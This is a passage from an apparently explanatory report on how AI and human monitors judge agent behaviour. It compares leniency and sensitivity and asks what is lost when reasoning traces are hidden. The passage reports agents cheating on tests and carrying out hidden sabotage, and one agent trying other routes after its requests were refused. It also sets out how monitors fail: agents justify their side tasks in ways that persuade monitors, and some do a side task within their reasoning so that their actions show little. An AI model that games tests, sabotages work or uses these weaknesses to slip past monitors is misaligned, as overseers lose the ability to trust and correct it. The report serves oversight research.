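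Strictness might be worthwhile if misses are bad enough. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account is worth its extra false alarms only if a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. But that figure is for their set of cases, half of which were flawed. If 1 in 10,000 were flawed, a miss would have to be about 150,000 times as bad.

Checking a restaurant against a list is also quite different from working out why an agent opened a file. In the restaurant task, the monitors were given all the facts and didn't have to judge anyone's motives. The result does show that AI monitors don't automatically accept a reassuring explanation, since they rejected more good work when the assistant's account sounded more thorough.

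### How instructions and thresholds set the lean

When a monitor gives scores, developers can make it more or less lenient by moving the threshold. A monitor that answers yes or no has its threshold inside the model, so developers can shift it only indirectly, through instructions or training.

Instructions can have the opposite of their intended effect. The evidence-based instructions in *AutoMonitor-Bench* tell the monitor to be conservative, not to speculate, and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence is insufficient, but they made all four models stricter, as the table shows. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest this is because asking monitors for quotations encourages them to over-interpret whatever they can quote. Showing the monitors a few labelled examples instead made GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stricter, but made DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-14B more lenient. A developer therefore has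 to measure a new instruction's effect on each model.

Auto mode deliberately gives its two stages different instructions. Anthropic tells the quick filter to "err on the side of blocking" and answer at once. The slower check gets the same prompt except for the final instruction, which is to reason carefully. The error rates given earlier imply a d′ of 2.9 and a c of −0.1 for the filter alone, and a d′ of 3.6 and a c of 0.8 with the slower check added, so the complete monitor is clearly lenient. It also separates the cases better than the filter alone. If the slower check had only raised the threshold, cutting false alarms to 0.4% would have increased misses to about 41%, but Anthropic measured 17%.

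The monitor also allowed more actions when it could read the user's messages, including some it should have blocked. Anthropic tried a version that saw only the agent's commands. That version had the fewest misses of any, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A monitor's prompt can also affect how it interprets ambiguous actions. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), the monitor's prompt includes the sentence "Sometimes benign actions look suspicious." It also includes a question about whether any of the agent's actions were unnecessary for its task. The sentence could make the monitor more lenient and the question could make it more suspicious, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger. Testing the monitor with and without each one would show how much it matters.

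Training can change how lenient a model is much more than a sentence in a prompt can. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on different kinds of misbehaviour and then tested how well they detected specification gaming in code. The original model had a c of 0.2. A copy trained on insecure code became a lenient monitor that missed 86% of the gaming and flagged 6% of the harmless cases, for a c of 1.3. A copy trained on sycophantic answers became a very strict one that missed 7% and flagged 89%, for a c of −1.4. Both copies were still poor at telling gaming from harmless cases, with a d′ of 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, against 0.4 before training.

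Some monitors that look lenient mainly struggle to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and new instructions wouldn't fix that. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode on tasks such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs. Among the 160 actions that reached the monitor, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. That gives a c of 0.5, which is lenient, but a sensitivity (d′) of about 0, much as in the earlier tests of vague requests. The figures are second-hand, and another AI model assigned most of the labels, with some human checking.

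## Do human overseers lean towards innocent explanations?

People lean towards innocent explanations, but usually less than one might infer from their miss rates. Human reviewers also miss a lot of harm because they can't tell it from harmless behaviour, or because they hardly look. After something has gone badly wrong, people often lean the other way and see intent in an accident.

### Telling lies from truths

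*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time without aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

If a verdict of "lie" counts as a flag, the hit rate is 47% and the false alarm rate is 39%, so sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are both about 0.2. People are slightly lenient, but their main problem is that they are bad at telling lies from truths. A judge with the same sensitivity and no bias would still miss about 46% of lies, compared with the 53% people actually miss. Sensitivity looks a little better, at about 0.4, when judges rate deceptiveness on a scale, but that is still far below the sensitivity of any monitor a company would want to rely on.

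*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested whether people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. Good signs do seem to be scarce. Of 158 behavioural signs that researchers have examined, most had no link to deception, and the rest were generally weak. The study also found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). A reviewer with this habit would probably be too suspicious of clumsy agents and too trusting of fluent ones.

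Truth-default theory is the best-known account of why people lean towards belief. As the communication researcher Timothy Levine summarises it in IAI's *When to believe lies*, people tend to believe others without considering that they might be lying, unless something triggers doubt. The trigger could be an obvious motive to lie, a statement they already know to be false, or a warning from a third party. The base-rate argument applies to conversation too. According to UBC Press's description of Levine's book *Duped*, a few prolific liars tell most lies, so believing people is right most of the time and the "truth bias" isn't really a bias.

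In truth-default theory, a person in the truth default hasn't started weighing the evidence, unlike a lenient monitor, who weighs it but demands a lot of it before becoming suspicious. Telling someone in the truth default to be stricter might achieve little if nothing they see prompts them to ask whether something is wrong.

Some psychologists doubt that people believe others by default. On the rival "adaptive lie detector" account, when a statement contains no good clue to whether it is true, people guess based on how common lying is in that kind of situation, so they would guess "lie" where lying is common. The two theories predict much the same thing for everyday conversation, but their predictions could differ for a reviewer who knows that agents often cheat on a certain kind of task.

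An early experiment fits poorly with both theories. Levine recalls deliberately raising people's suspicion and finding that even the most suspicious group still leaned towards belief. That lean should have shrunk a lot if suspicion ends the default to belief, or if people simply go by the odds of being lied to. A general warning to reviewers that agents may deceive them could therefore do little to reduce their lean towards belief.

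### Looking for something rare

Reviewers of AI agents usually look for something very rare, and people are more likely to miss rare things. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In follow-up experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity made searchers more willing to say a target was absent, but had little effect on their ability to tell whether one was there.

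Haste may explain part of the effect. When searchers can correct their last answer, they catch some of their own misses, because they had noticed the target but responded too fast.

Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed a much larger dataset of millions of searches in an airport-screening game. The game had 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which were ultra-rare, appearing less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of the ultra-rare ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff attributes this to players adjusting to how often each item turned up.

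A reviewer who catches AI agents making careless mistakes every day gets practice at spotting those mistakes, but could still overlook the first hidden aim in a year. Some leniency is reasonable when hidden aims are rare, but a bored reviewer will probably be more lenient than the harm from a miss would justify.

### Reading intent into accidents

Other research finds the opposite tendency. In 2008, the psychologist Evelyn Rosset gave people short descriptions of actions, most of which usually happen by accident, and asked whether each was done on purpose. People chose "on purpose" more often when they had to answer quickly. Rosset concluded that people assume intent first and need effort to set that assumption aside. In 2012, Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow found no such preference in their own experiments, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

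Harm has a more reliable influence on whether people judge an action intentional. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who hears that a profitable programme will also damage the environment, says that this doesn't matter, and approves it. Of those who read this version, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, the chairman was just as indifferent but the programme would help the environment, and only 23% said that the chairman helped it intentionally. In the build example, an agent that ran a broad clean-up command without caring whether it also deleted the log would resemble this chairman. People may well say that it deleted the log on purpose, and could then easily infer that it had a hidden aim.

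Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. Baron and Hershey described a surgeon's decision to operate and found that people rated it as worse if the patient died, even though the surgeon had known the same facts either way. In an earlier experiment by Fischhoff, people who had learned how a little-known war ended thought that this ending had been more likely all along. An investigator who reads a transcript after a breach also knows the outcome, so a credentials read that looked like routine untidiness before the breach can now look like an obvious warning.

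People may not treat AI in quite the same way. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a scenario in which a user set a harmless goal and an AI chose harmful means of reaching it, which led to financial losses. Participants assigned more blame to the AI than to the user and thought the AI was better able to foresee the harm, and 26% of their explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability. These responses are natural because the AI in the scenario did choose the harmful means, so they aren't evidence of a bias.

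*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found that people generally blamed AI agents about as much as humans or companies. But they blamed an AI less, and thought it knew less, when the risk it took caused harm than when the same risk caused none, which is the reverse of the usual outcome effect. Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that people want someone to be responsible for actual harm and don't think an AI can be. If so, reviewers might be more forgiving of an agent after it causes harm and blame its developer instead.

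### Spies and the people who worked with them

An insider threat is the risk of harm from somebody with legitimate access to an organisation. Since 2012, minimum standards for detecting insider threats have required US federal agencies to combine records from security, personnel, counter-intelligence and computer monitoring. Behavioural indicators include unexplained money, a grievance or undeclared foreign contacts. Technical indicators include bulk copying, or opening files unrelated to the person's job.

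Combining behavioural and technical signs is useful because they come from separate records. Take the workforce from the polygraph study, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. Suppose half of the spies and 2% of loyal employees show a behavioural sign. Only about 2% of the people with that sign would be spies. Suppose also that half of the spies and 1% of loyal employees show a technical sign. If the signs are independent, about 2.5 spies and 2 loyal employees would show both, so more than half of the people with both would be spies. However, requiring both signs would miss 7 or 8 of the 10 spies. Independence is also doubtful, since a divorce might leave a loyal employee both short of money and working at strange hours.

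Those programmes grew partly out of cases in which people had noticed something suspicious and explained it away. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until 2001. In 1990, his brother-in-law, also an FBI employee, told a supervisor that Hanssen had unexplained cash and might be spying. Nobody followed it up. A few years later, Hanssen broke into a senior colleague's computer and showed the colleague a classified document from it. He said he was demonstrating a security weakness, and the FBI accepted that. Technicians later found password-cracking software on his own computer, and the FBI also accepted his explanation that he had needed an administrator's password for a printer.

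Each explanation was plausible by itself, and nobody considered the cash, the break-in and the software together. The Justice Department's inspector general, who reviewed the case in 2003, concluded that Hanssen went undetected for so long more because of weak internal security at the FBI than because of any great cunning.

The FBI was not lenient in general, however. It knew that somebody was leaking secrets and spent years pursuing a CIA officer who turned out to be innocent. Investigators reportedly took the officer's unremarkable behaviour as a sign of a very skilled spy. Outside evidence corrected both mistakes. In 2000, the FBI obtained part of Russia's file on the spy, including a recording of a phone call. Investigators expected to hear the CIA officer but recognised Hanssen's voice.

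Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001. In 1996, a colleague reported a suspicion about Montes to a security officer, partly because of how Montes had behaved during a crisis over two civilian planes that Cuba had shot down. The officer interviewed Montes, found the answers reasonable and closed the matter. Montes had passed a polygraph two years earlier. In 2000, the same officer heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, remembered the 1996 interview and found that the known details about the agent fitted Montes.

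Truth-default theory fits the Montes case well. A third party triggered doubt, a good conversation settled it, and only a second trigger four years later revived it. The first report still had some value, because without it the officer might not have thought of Montes. For the same reason, a flag on an agent is worth keeping after it has been cleared.

But reviews of caught spies make the signs look more telling than they were, because the reviewers start from somebody they know is guilty and work backwards. They learn how often spies had unexplained cash or a strange story about a printer, but not how often loyal employees did, and a likelihood ratio needs both figures. The innocent CIA officer is a rare example from the loyal group, and investigators went badly wrong in his case by treating weak evidence as strong.

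### People overseeing AI agents

Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* summarises an experiment at Northeastern University in which 107 developers each spent five hours building a shopping app with a coding agent. The agent had a hidden objective to send personal data (all of it synthetic) to an outside address. Of the 88 sessions without an AI monitor, 83 ended with the malicious code in the project.

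Another 19 developers had a monitor that displayed security warnings. It flagged the sabotage in 16 of those sessions, but 9 of the 16 developers still accepted the malicious code, although most of the nine had written software for more than three years. Six of the nine had barely reviewed the code. Some developers who asked about the suspicious code believed the agent's explanation. Average trust in coding agents rose from 3.52 to 3.71 out of 5 during the sessions, then fell to 2.98 when the researchers revealed what had happened.

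The misses don't establish that these developers were lenient, because every session contained sabotage and there is no false alarm rate to compare them with. Most of the misses also look more like the truth default than a judgement in the agent's favour, because a developer who doesn't read the code hasn't judged it. The researchers set the agents up to sabotage the work, which matters for estimating how often this would happen in practice, but much less for estimating whether people would notice.

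In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 participants check an agent's code in six short programming tasks each. The code was correct in two tasks, failed its tests in two, and passed its tests despite a silent defect in the other two. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

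Unlike the developers in the sabotage experiment, nearly all of them did check:

- In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required tests.
- In 40, they looked at a risk that was specific to the task.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, they understood what that evidence meant.

Generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own code, accounted for the largest share of the misses. In five cases, the participant had the evidence on screen but judged it to be fine. These cases are the closest in this study to an innocent interpretation of a bad sign, and they explain only a small share of the misses.

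Participants learned halfway through how well they had done. After that, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but their checks were better aimed. A visible failure also seemed to make them more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the speed of the decline is uncertain, but a decline is what one would expect if doubt needs a trigger and wears off.

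A third study does let us calculate leniency. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. The d′ and c values here are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

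| Summary of the agent's work | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of its steps | 39% | 8% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 17% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 0% | 2.2 | 0.7 |

People leaned towards accepting the answer with all three designs, and much more strongly than the judges of lies did. Each design had only about 24 wrong answers and 12 right ones, and the questions differed between designs, so the differences between rows are only suggestive. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier session, one participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

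A sensible-looking process is weak evidence that the result is correct, because an agent that makes a small error follows nearly the same process as one that doesn't. The checklist may have worked better because it directed people to what had to be true of the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the checklist into a full interface and tested it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster but were no more accurate overall, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

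### Can people read intent from actions alone?

All of those participants judged the quality of work. Two other studies asked people directly about bad intent, and their results differ widely.

In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), people read short sequences of actions, without any reasoning, from fields such as law, politics and cybersecurity. Half of the sequences were building up to something unethical, but the researchers had cut them off before the first openly unethical step. The readers' average F1 score, which combines the share of these sequences they flagged with the share of their flags that were correct, was 0.91. Flagging every sequence would have scored 0.67, and the best AI monitor scored 0.85.

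This is good evidence that people can recognise a harmful plan from individually innocent steps, but it has several limitations. The researchers dropped annotators who scored below 0.3, which raised the average. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An AI model wrote the sequences, so the harmful ones may be more coherent than real misconduct. Most importantly, the annotators knew they were looking for harmful plans, half of the cases contained one, and no case was longer than ten steps. The developers in the sabotage experiment had five hours of work in front of them and no reason to expect an attack.

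People did much worse in *RogueAI* (2026), a public game in Italy. Players questioned two AI agents, one of which had instructions to deceive them, and correctly identified the deceptive one in 56.6% of 415 sessions. Leniency can't explain this result, because players had to choose one agent and couldn't call both innocent. Their score is in effect an AUROC of 0.57, or a d′ of about 0.2, which is as low as in ordinary lie detection. The deceptive agent gave shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers, but players didn't use these cues.

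The two studies differ in many ways, but it seems particularly relevant that the *PreAct-Bench* readers judged what an agent did, while the *RogueAI* players judged what it said. If that explains even part of the gap, a human reviewer could judge an agent better from a good record of its actions than by interviewing it.

People who supervise agents often don't ask about intent. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) judged an agent's request by whether it fitted the task and whether they could undo the result. Several described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked. One practitioner had refused several requests, watched the agent try another route, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites earlier interviews with 17 developers whose oversight consisted of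 spot checks and rules of thumb.

### Whether seeing the reasoning changes the verdict

In the closest test of this, people judged whether an AI's answers were correct, rather than what an agent intended. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed participants hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for correct judgments. The table counts a rejected answer as a flag, and its figures are calculated from the study's accuracy and recall.

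| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 48% | 35% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 45% | 24% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 42% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

People who saw only the answer performed almost exactly like the judges of lies, though this is a coincidence. Seeing the full trace made people more lenient. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, but that seems too harsh, because people who saw the trace also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only about 2 points more of the wrong ones. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of each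 kind, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

The trace didn't help anyone catch wrong answers. If the same holds for agents, showing human reviewers the trace would mostly keep them from flagging innocent agents and do little to raise the share of misbehavior they catch. There is good reason to hope it would help more with agents, because an agent's trace can contain an outright admission, while the trace behind a wrong physics answer seldom makes the mistake obvious. The arguments for and against gave about the same sensitivity as the full trace without the extra leniency, so a reviewer might do well to ask for the best case against an agent along with the agent's own account.

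People also seem to rely on an agent's reasoning when they can see it. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), most participants relied mainly on the agent's stated reasoning, and many missed quick actions, such as the agent adding something to a shopping cart. Without a trace, such reviewers would lose their main source of information and would have had little practice interpreting actions.

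### What carries over from people to agents

Insider-threat programmes look for both technical signs and personal ones, such as changes in a person's finances, marriage or foreign travel. An AI agent has no personal signs to check. Its technical signs can still be monitored, but those from a single run are seldom independent, so combining them loses most of its benefit. The nearest substitute for the personal signs is the same model's behaviour in other runs.

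A company can also use those other runs to measure how often a harmless agent opens the credentials file, by running the build repair a thousand times and counting. In the spy reviews, nobody could have counted the loyal FBI employees with a cracking tool and a printer problem. If the company knows which runs were harmless, the measured frequency gives it the denominator of the likelihood ratio directly.

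In a dataset of agent transcripts, METR (2025) included 1,014 runs that people had reviewed and found harmless, and 8,229 more that it presumed harmless because no problem had shown up. Based on the reviewed runs, it expected about 6% of the presumed-harmless runs, or nearly 500, to be mislabeled. Errors at that rate can badly distort a comparison between misbehaving and harmless runs. Suppose a sign appears in 50% of misbehaving runs and 1% of harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 50. If 6% of the runs labeled harmless actually misbehaved, the sign would appear in about 4% of that group, and the ratio would seem to be only 13.

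Some of the pressure towards leniency should be weaker with agents. Accusing a colleague of treason is a grave step, so Hanssen's superiors had good reason to prefer the story about the printer. Pausing an agent doesn't ruin anyone's life. But the developers who accepted sabotaged code did so because they were busy, the tests passed and they were used to clicking "approve". Those pressures are probably stronger with agents than with people, because an agent produces so much work and nearly all of it is fine.

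Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice, with frequent targets and immediate feedback, kept searchers' thresholds at a better level when they went back to looking for rare targets. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans that their staff examine. This kind of practice is easier to arrange with AI agents, because a company could have an agent misbehave on purpose in a sealed copy of its systems and mix those runs into the reviewers' queue. The runs would keep reviewers in practice and measure their hit rate. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the effect of a visible failure faded, which suggests that such runs would have to appear often. They should include hidden aims as well as everyday blunders, since players in the screening game stayed good at spotting only the items they kept seeing.

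## What is lost when the reasoning is hidden

The most direct way to measure how much a reasoning trace helps a monitor is to have the same monitor judge the same runs with and without it, and several teams have done this or something close to it. Hiding the trace usually makes monitors worse at telling harmful runs from harmless ones. It's much less clear whether hiding it also makes them more lenient, because most published results are reported in a form that can't show this.

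### An early comparison on coding tasks

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes an early result from monitoring an OpenAI model during training. The model had to add features to software so that all the tests passed. It found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work, and both spread to nearly every task.

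The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, with instructions to look for this kind of cheating. One version was given the agent's reasoning trace, commands and final output, while the other was given everything except the trace.

| | Without the trace | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, first cheat | 40% | 93% |
| Hit rate, second cheat | 80% | 97% |
| Hit rate, both together | 60% | 95% |
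| Share of flags that were correct (approximate) | 81% | 77% |

These cheats weren't very ambiguous. Once the researchers knew about them, a simple text search of the actions could find them, yet the action-only monitor missed 40% of the cases. The trace therefore seems to have helped partly by making the cheats easier to recognize. A better action-only monitor might recover that part of the loss, but it couldn't recover information that the actions never contained, such as why an agent opened a credentials file.

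Baker and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate, but the share of correct flags is a partial substitute. Call that share P, the base rate of cheating π, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. Correct flags make up πH of all runs and false ones (1 − π)F, so P = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F), which rearranges to

$$F = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{H(1-P)}{P}$$

The monitor with the trace had about twice the false alarm rate of the monitor without it. The base rate is unknown, but it doesn't affect this ratio because both monitors read the same runs. Hiding the trace reduced both hits and false alarms, as a shift towards leniency would.

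Such a shift can't explain much of the loss, though. The table covers three base rates. Its last column gives the hit rate that the monitor with the trace would have had if the only change had been a higher threshold, set to match the action-only monitor's false alarm rate.

| Assumed base rate | False alarm rate, without / with trace | d′, without / with | c, without / with | Hit rate if only the threshold had moved |
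|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% / 0.29% | 3.2 / 4.4 | 1.4 / 0.6 | 92% |
| 10% | 1.6% / 3.2% | 2.4 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 91% |
| 50% | 14% / 28% | 1.3 / 2.2 | 0.4 / −0.5 | 87% |

The actual hit rate without the trace was 60%. A stricter demand for evidence would account for between 3 and 8 of the 35 points lost, and the rest is lost sensitivity. This estimate is rough, partly because the researchers counted a flag as correct only if it matched one of the two known cheats. The monitors were looking for any cheating, so some of the flags counted as false alarms were probably correct. If the monitor with the trace found more of these other cheats, which seems likely, hiding the trace reduced sensitivity even more than the table suggests.

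A trace's usefulness also depends on how openly the agent describes what it is doing. In a follow-up experiment, the hit rate of a monitor that read only the trace rose to nearly 100% during training because the agent became more open about its cheating. The monitor itself did not change, and its hit rate would fall if an agent became less open.

### Results at a fixed false alarm rate

In an evaluation published in January 2026, each agent had an ordinary main task, such as a machine-learning exercise, and a short side task that the monitor was not told about. Some side tasks were harmless in themselves, like counting the fruit in a list, and others were not, like installing a package with a known security hole. There were only six main tasks and nine side tasks. The monitor gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. For each pairing of monitor and agent, the evaluators set the threshold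 so that 5% of the runs without a side task would be flagged.

With GPT-5 as the agent, the monitors caught an average of 52% of the completed side tasks without the reasoning trace (d′ of about 1.7) and 80% with it (d′ of about 2.5). To catch 80% without the trace, they would have needed a false alarm rate of about 20% instead of 5%. The absence of a flag was also weaker evidence that there was no side task. It cut the odds of one by about half without the trace, compared with 79% with it.

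The trace made less difference when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5. One possible reason is that the monitors had only summaries of its reasoning, whereas they had GPT-5's raw text. Another is that they already caught this agent very often from its actions alone. The evaluation's results fit either explanation. If the first is right, summaries help monitors less than raw reasoning does, which matters because many customers can get only summaries.

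Anyone who calculated c from the GPT-5 figures would get 0.4 with the trace and 0.8 without it, and might conclude that hiding the trace had made the monitors more lenient. But this increase is an artefact. With false alarms fixed at 5%, the threshold is always 1.64 standard deviations above the harmless peak, so

$$c = 1.64 - \frac{d'}{2}$$

Any loss of sensitivity then automatically raises c by half that amount. Because the evaluators chose the threshold, c doesn't measure how much evidence the monitors would have required if they had set it themselves.

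Some individual cases look like leniency. The evaluators found that monitors fairly often noticed behaviour unrelated to the task but did not consider it suspicious enough to flag. GPT-4o, for example, saw an agent download and run a tool that searches for security weaknesses, and reasoned that this could be part of exploring the main task. For one pairing with GPT-5 as the monitor, a threshold score of only 0.12 produced a 5% false alarm rate. If a company had told that monitor to flag a run only when misbehaviour seemed more likely than not, it would probably have missed many more side tasks. However, nobody counted how often the same monitors dismissed such behaviour when the trace was visible, so these cases don't show that hiding the trace caused the leniency.

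The strongest monitors mostly failed on runs where the agent could do nearly all of the side task in its reasoning, which left almost nothing to notice in its actions. The evaluators doubted that even a very capable monitor should be expected to catch these runs. The loss in Baker and colleagues' experiment was different because the evidence there was visible.

If the trace is hidden, a company may also need a more capable monitor. When monitors couldn't see the reasoning, the more capable an agent was relative to the monitor, the more likely it was to go uncaught. With traces, GPT-4o had been able to oversee a much stronger agent. The evaluation has too little data on visible reasoning to show how much a trace makes up for a weak monitor.

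The 28-point gain could overestimate how much a trace would help with a careful agent. These agents had no training in hiding their reasoning and often discussed the side task openly in their traces.

### When the full record is worse than part of it

If extra information always helped, a monitor that saw everything would do at least as well as one that saw only part of the record. A separate experiment found that it often does worse. The experimenters gave agents a sabotage task alongside their real work in three settings: long runs as a personal assistant, machine-learning projects, and short programming problems. They then compared four ways of presenting the record:

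- The monitor sees only the actions.
- The monitor sees only the trace.
- The monitor sees both.
- One model reads both and copies out suspicious passages. A second model, which sees only those passages and a description of the agent's task, gives the suspicion score.

Across eight combinations of monitor and setting, the monitors generally did best when shown a selection from the trace rather than everything, which the experimenters call the "less-is-more effect". Showing the monitor everything worked best in only one combination, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitoring the assistant runs. The effect isn't a reason to hide the trace, because the action-only monitor was never the best and was the worst in five combinations.

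The experimenters' explanation is that agents often describe their side task openly, sometimes quoting it word for word, and the monitor comes to believe that the user asked for it, even though the monitor has the user's full instructions. METR's AI analysts made a similar mistake with the Hugging Face transcripts. In the two-stage version, the second model sees far fewer of the agent's justifications, so it can more easily notice that the suspicious passages don't match the task.

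Long traces can also make sabotage harder to catch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work with its reasoning mode on or off, and the experimenters counted anything it wrote outside its commands as its trace. With subtle side tasks, a monitor that read only the trace caught 62% of the sabotage with reasoning off and 20% with it on, although the transcripts with reasoning off were about a tenth as long. But with good enough filtering, agents that reasoned were easier to monitor than equivalent agents that didn't. The longer traces contained useful evidence that the simpler monitors had trouble finding.

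The two-stage monitor helped most on the short programming problems. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles and a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the best alternative. Using the stronger GPT-4.1 in only the second role raised the gain to 31.5 points. The extra expense was modest because the second model processes so little text.

The gain didn't carry over to the assistant runs. In those runs, the first model fairly often judged the side task harmless or invented a justification for it, so it failed to copy out the most suspicious passages. The second model couldn't correct this because it never received those passages. A company that uses this design should check what the first stage leaves out, as well as how good the final scores are.

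This study can't show whether monitors that accepted agents' excuses were lenient, because it reports only hit rates at a fixed false alarm rate and a version of AUROC, both of which measure sensitivity. In the bell-curve model, an excuse that makes only harmful runs look better moves the harmful curve towards the harmless one, which would appear in the study's scores as lost sensitivity. If agents' explanations made all runs look better by the same amount, a monitor with an unchanged threshold would miss more sabotage, but the scores wouldn't change.

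Traces were also more useful to monitors when the agents didn't expect anyone to read them. Monitors that used the trace did much better when the experimenters told the agents that they had a private place to think, then showed the monitor what they wrote there. Monitors that saw only actions did about equally well either way, which suggests that these agents, all fairly old by now, didn't use the privacy to plan subtler sabotage. A company that tests the usefulness of traces on agents that believe they are unobserved will probably overestimate how much hiding the traces would weaken its monitoring.

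### What developers publish about their own monitors

AI companies now run some of these comparisons themselves. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by October 2026. One of their criteria was "uplift", the improvement in a monitor's performance when it can read the trace as well as the actions. All three companies report something of the kind:

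- OpenAI first included it in a standard release with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. Its reporting of detection rates builds on the test suite in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Guan and colleagues.
- Anthropic compares monitors with and without the reasoning on SHADE-Arena, the source of the assistant runs above.
- Google DeepMind reports results for action-only, trace-only and combined monitors.

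The companies use different tasks, conditions and measures, so nobody can tell from these reports whose traces are most useful. Outsiders also have trouble checking the figures because they would need the raw traces.

The blog post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's description of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which use the same three kinds of monitor and score each by its hit rate. To show whether a monitor loses sensitivity without the trace or just becomes more lenient, a developer would also have to publish its false alarm rate with and without the trace, at the same threshold. Graded suspicion scores for the harmless runs would be even better.

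Of the comparisons of AI monitors above, only Baker and colleagues' reports enough data to try to separate leniency from sensitivity. It suggests that hiding the trace made GPT-4o somewhat more lenient. The best evidence on people is from Palod and colleagues, whose participants were instead more lenient when they could read the trace. The tasks differed too much to compare people with GPT-4o fairly, but together the studies don't support a general rule that monitors become more lenient when they can't see the reasoning. In both studies, sensitivity fell when the reasoning was hidden.

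Monitoring actions alone can still work quite well, as the black-box monitors of scheming showed. Davies and Bearman argue that preserving traces is worthwhile only if they add information that the actions don't already reveal. If monitors gain less from traces than they used to, either the traces have become less informative or action-only monitors have improved, and a company would want to know which before it stopped keeping traces readable.

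### Agents that write less down

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters hid the reasoning. Increasingly, the reasoning may never be written down at all. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

One of those properties is the need to write reasoning down. UK AISI measures it by asking models to solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. An estimate from September had put Astra at about 30 minutes, but UK AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in its training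 data. Outsiders can't easily check the result because customers can't turn off Astra's reasoning.

The result weakens the argument that an agent would have to write out any elaborate plan, although doing mathematics without writing out the steps is a different skill from plotting that way. A trace from a model like Astra might leave out the reason for a series of actions much more complicated than the two quick steps in the build example.

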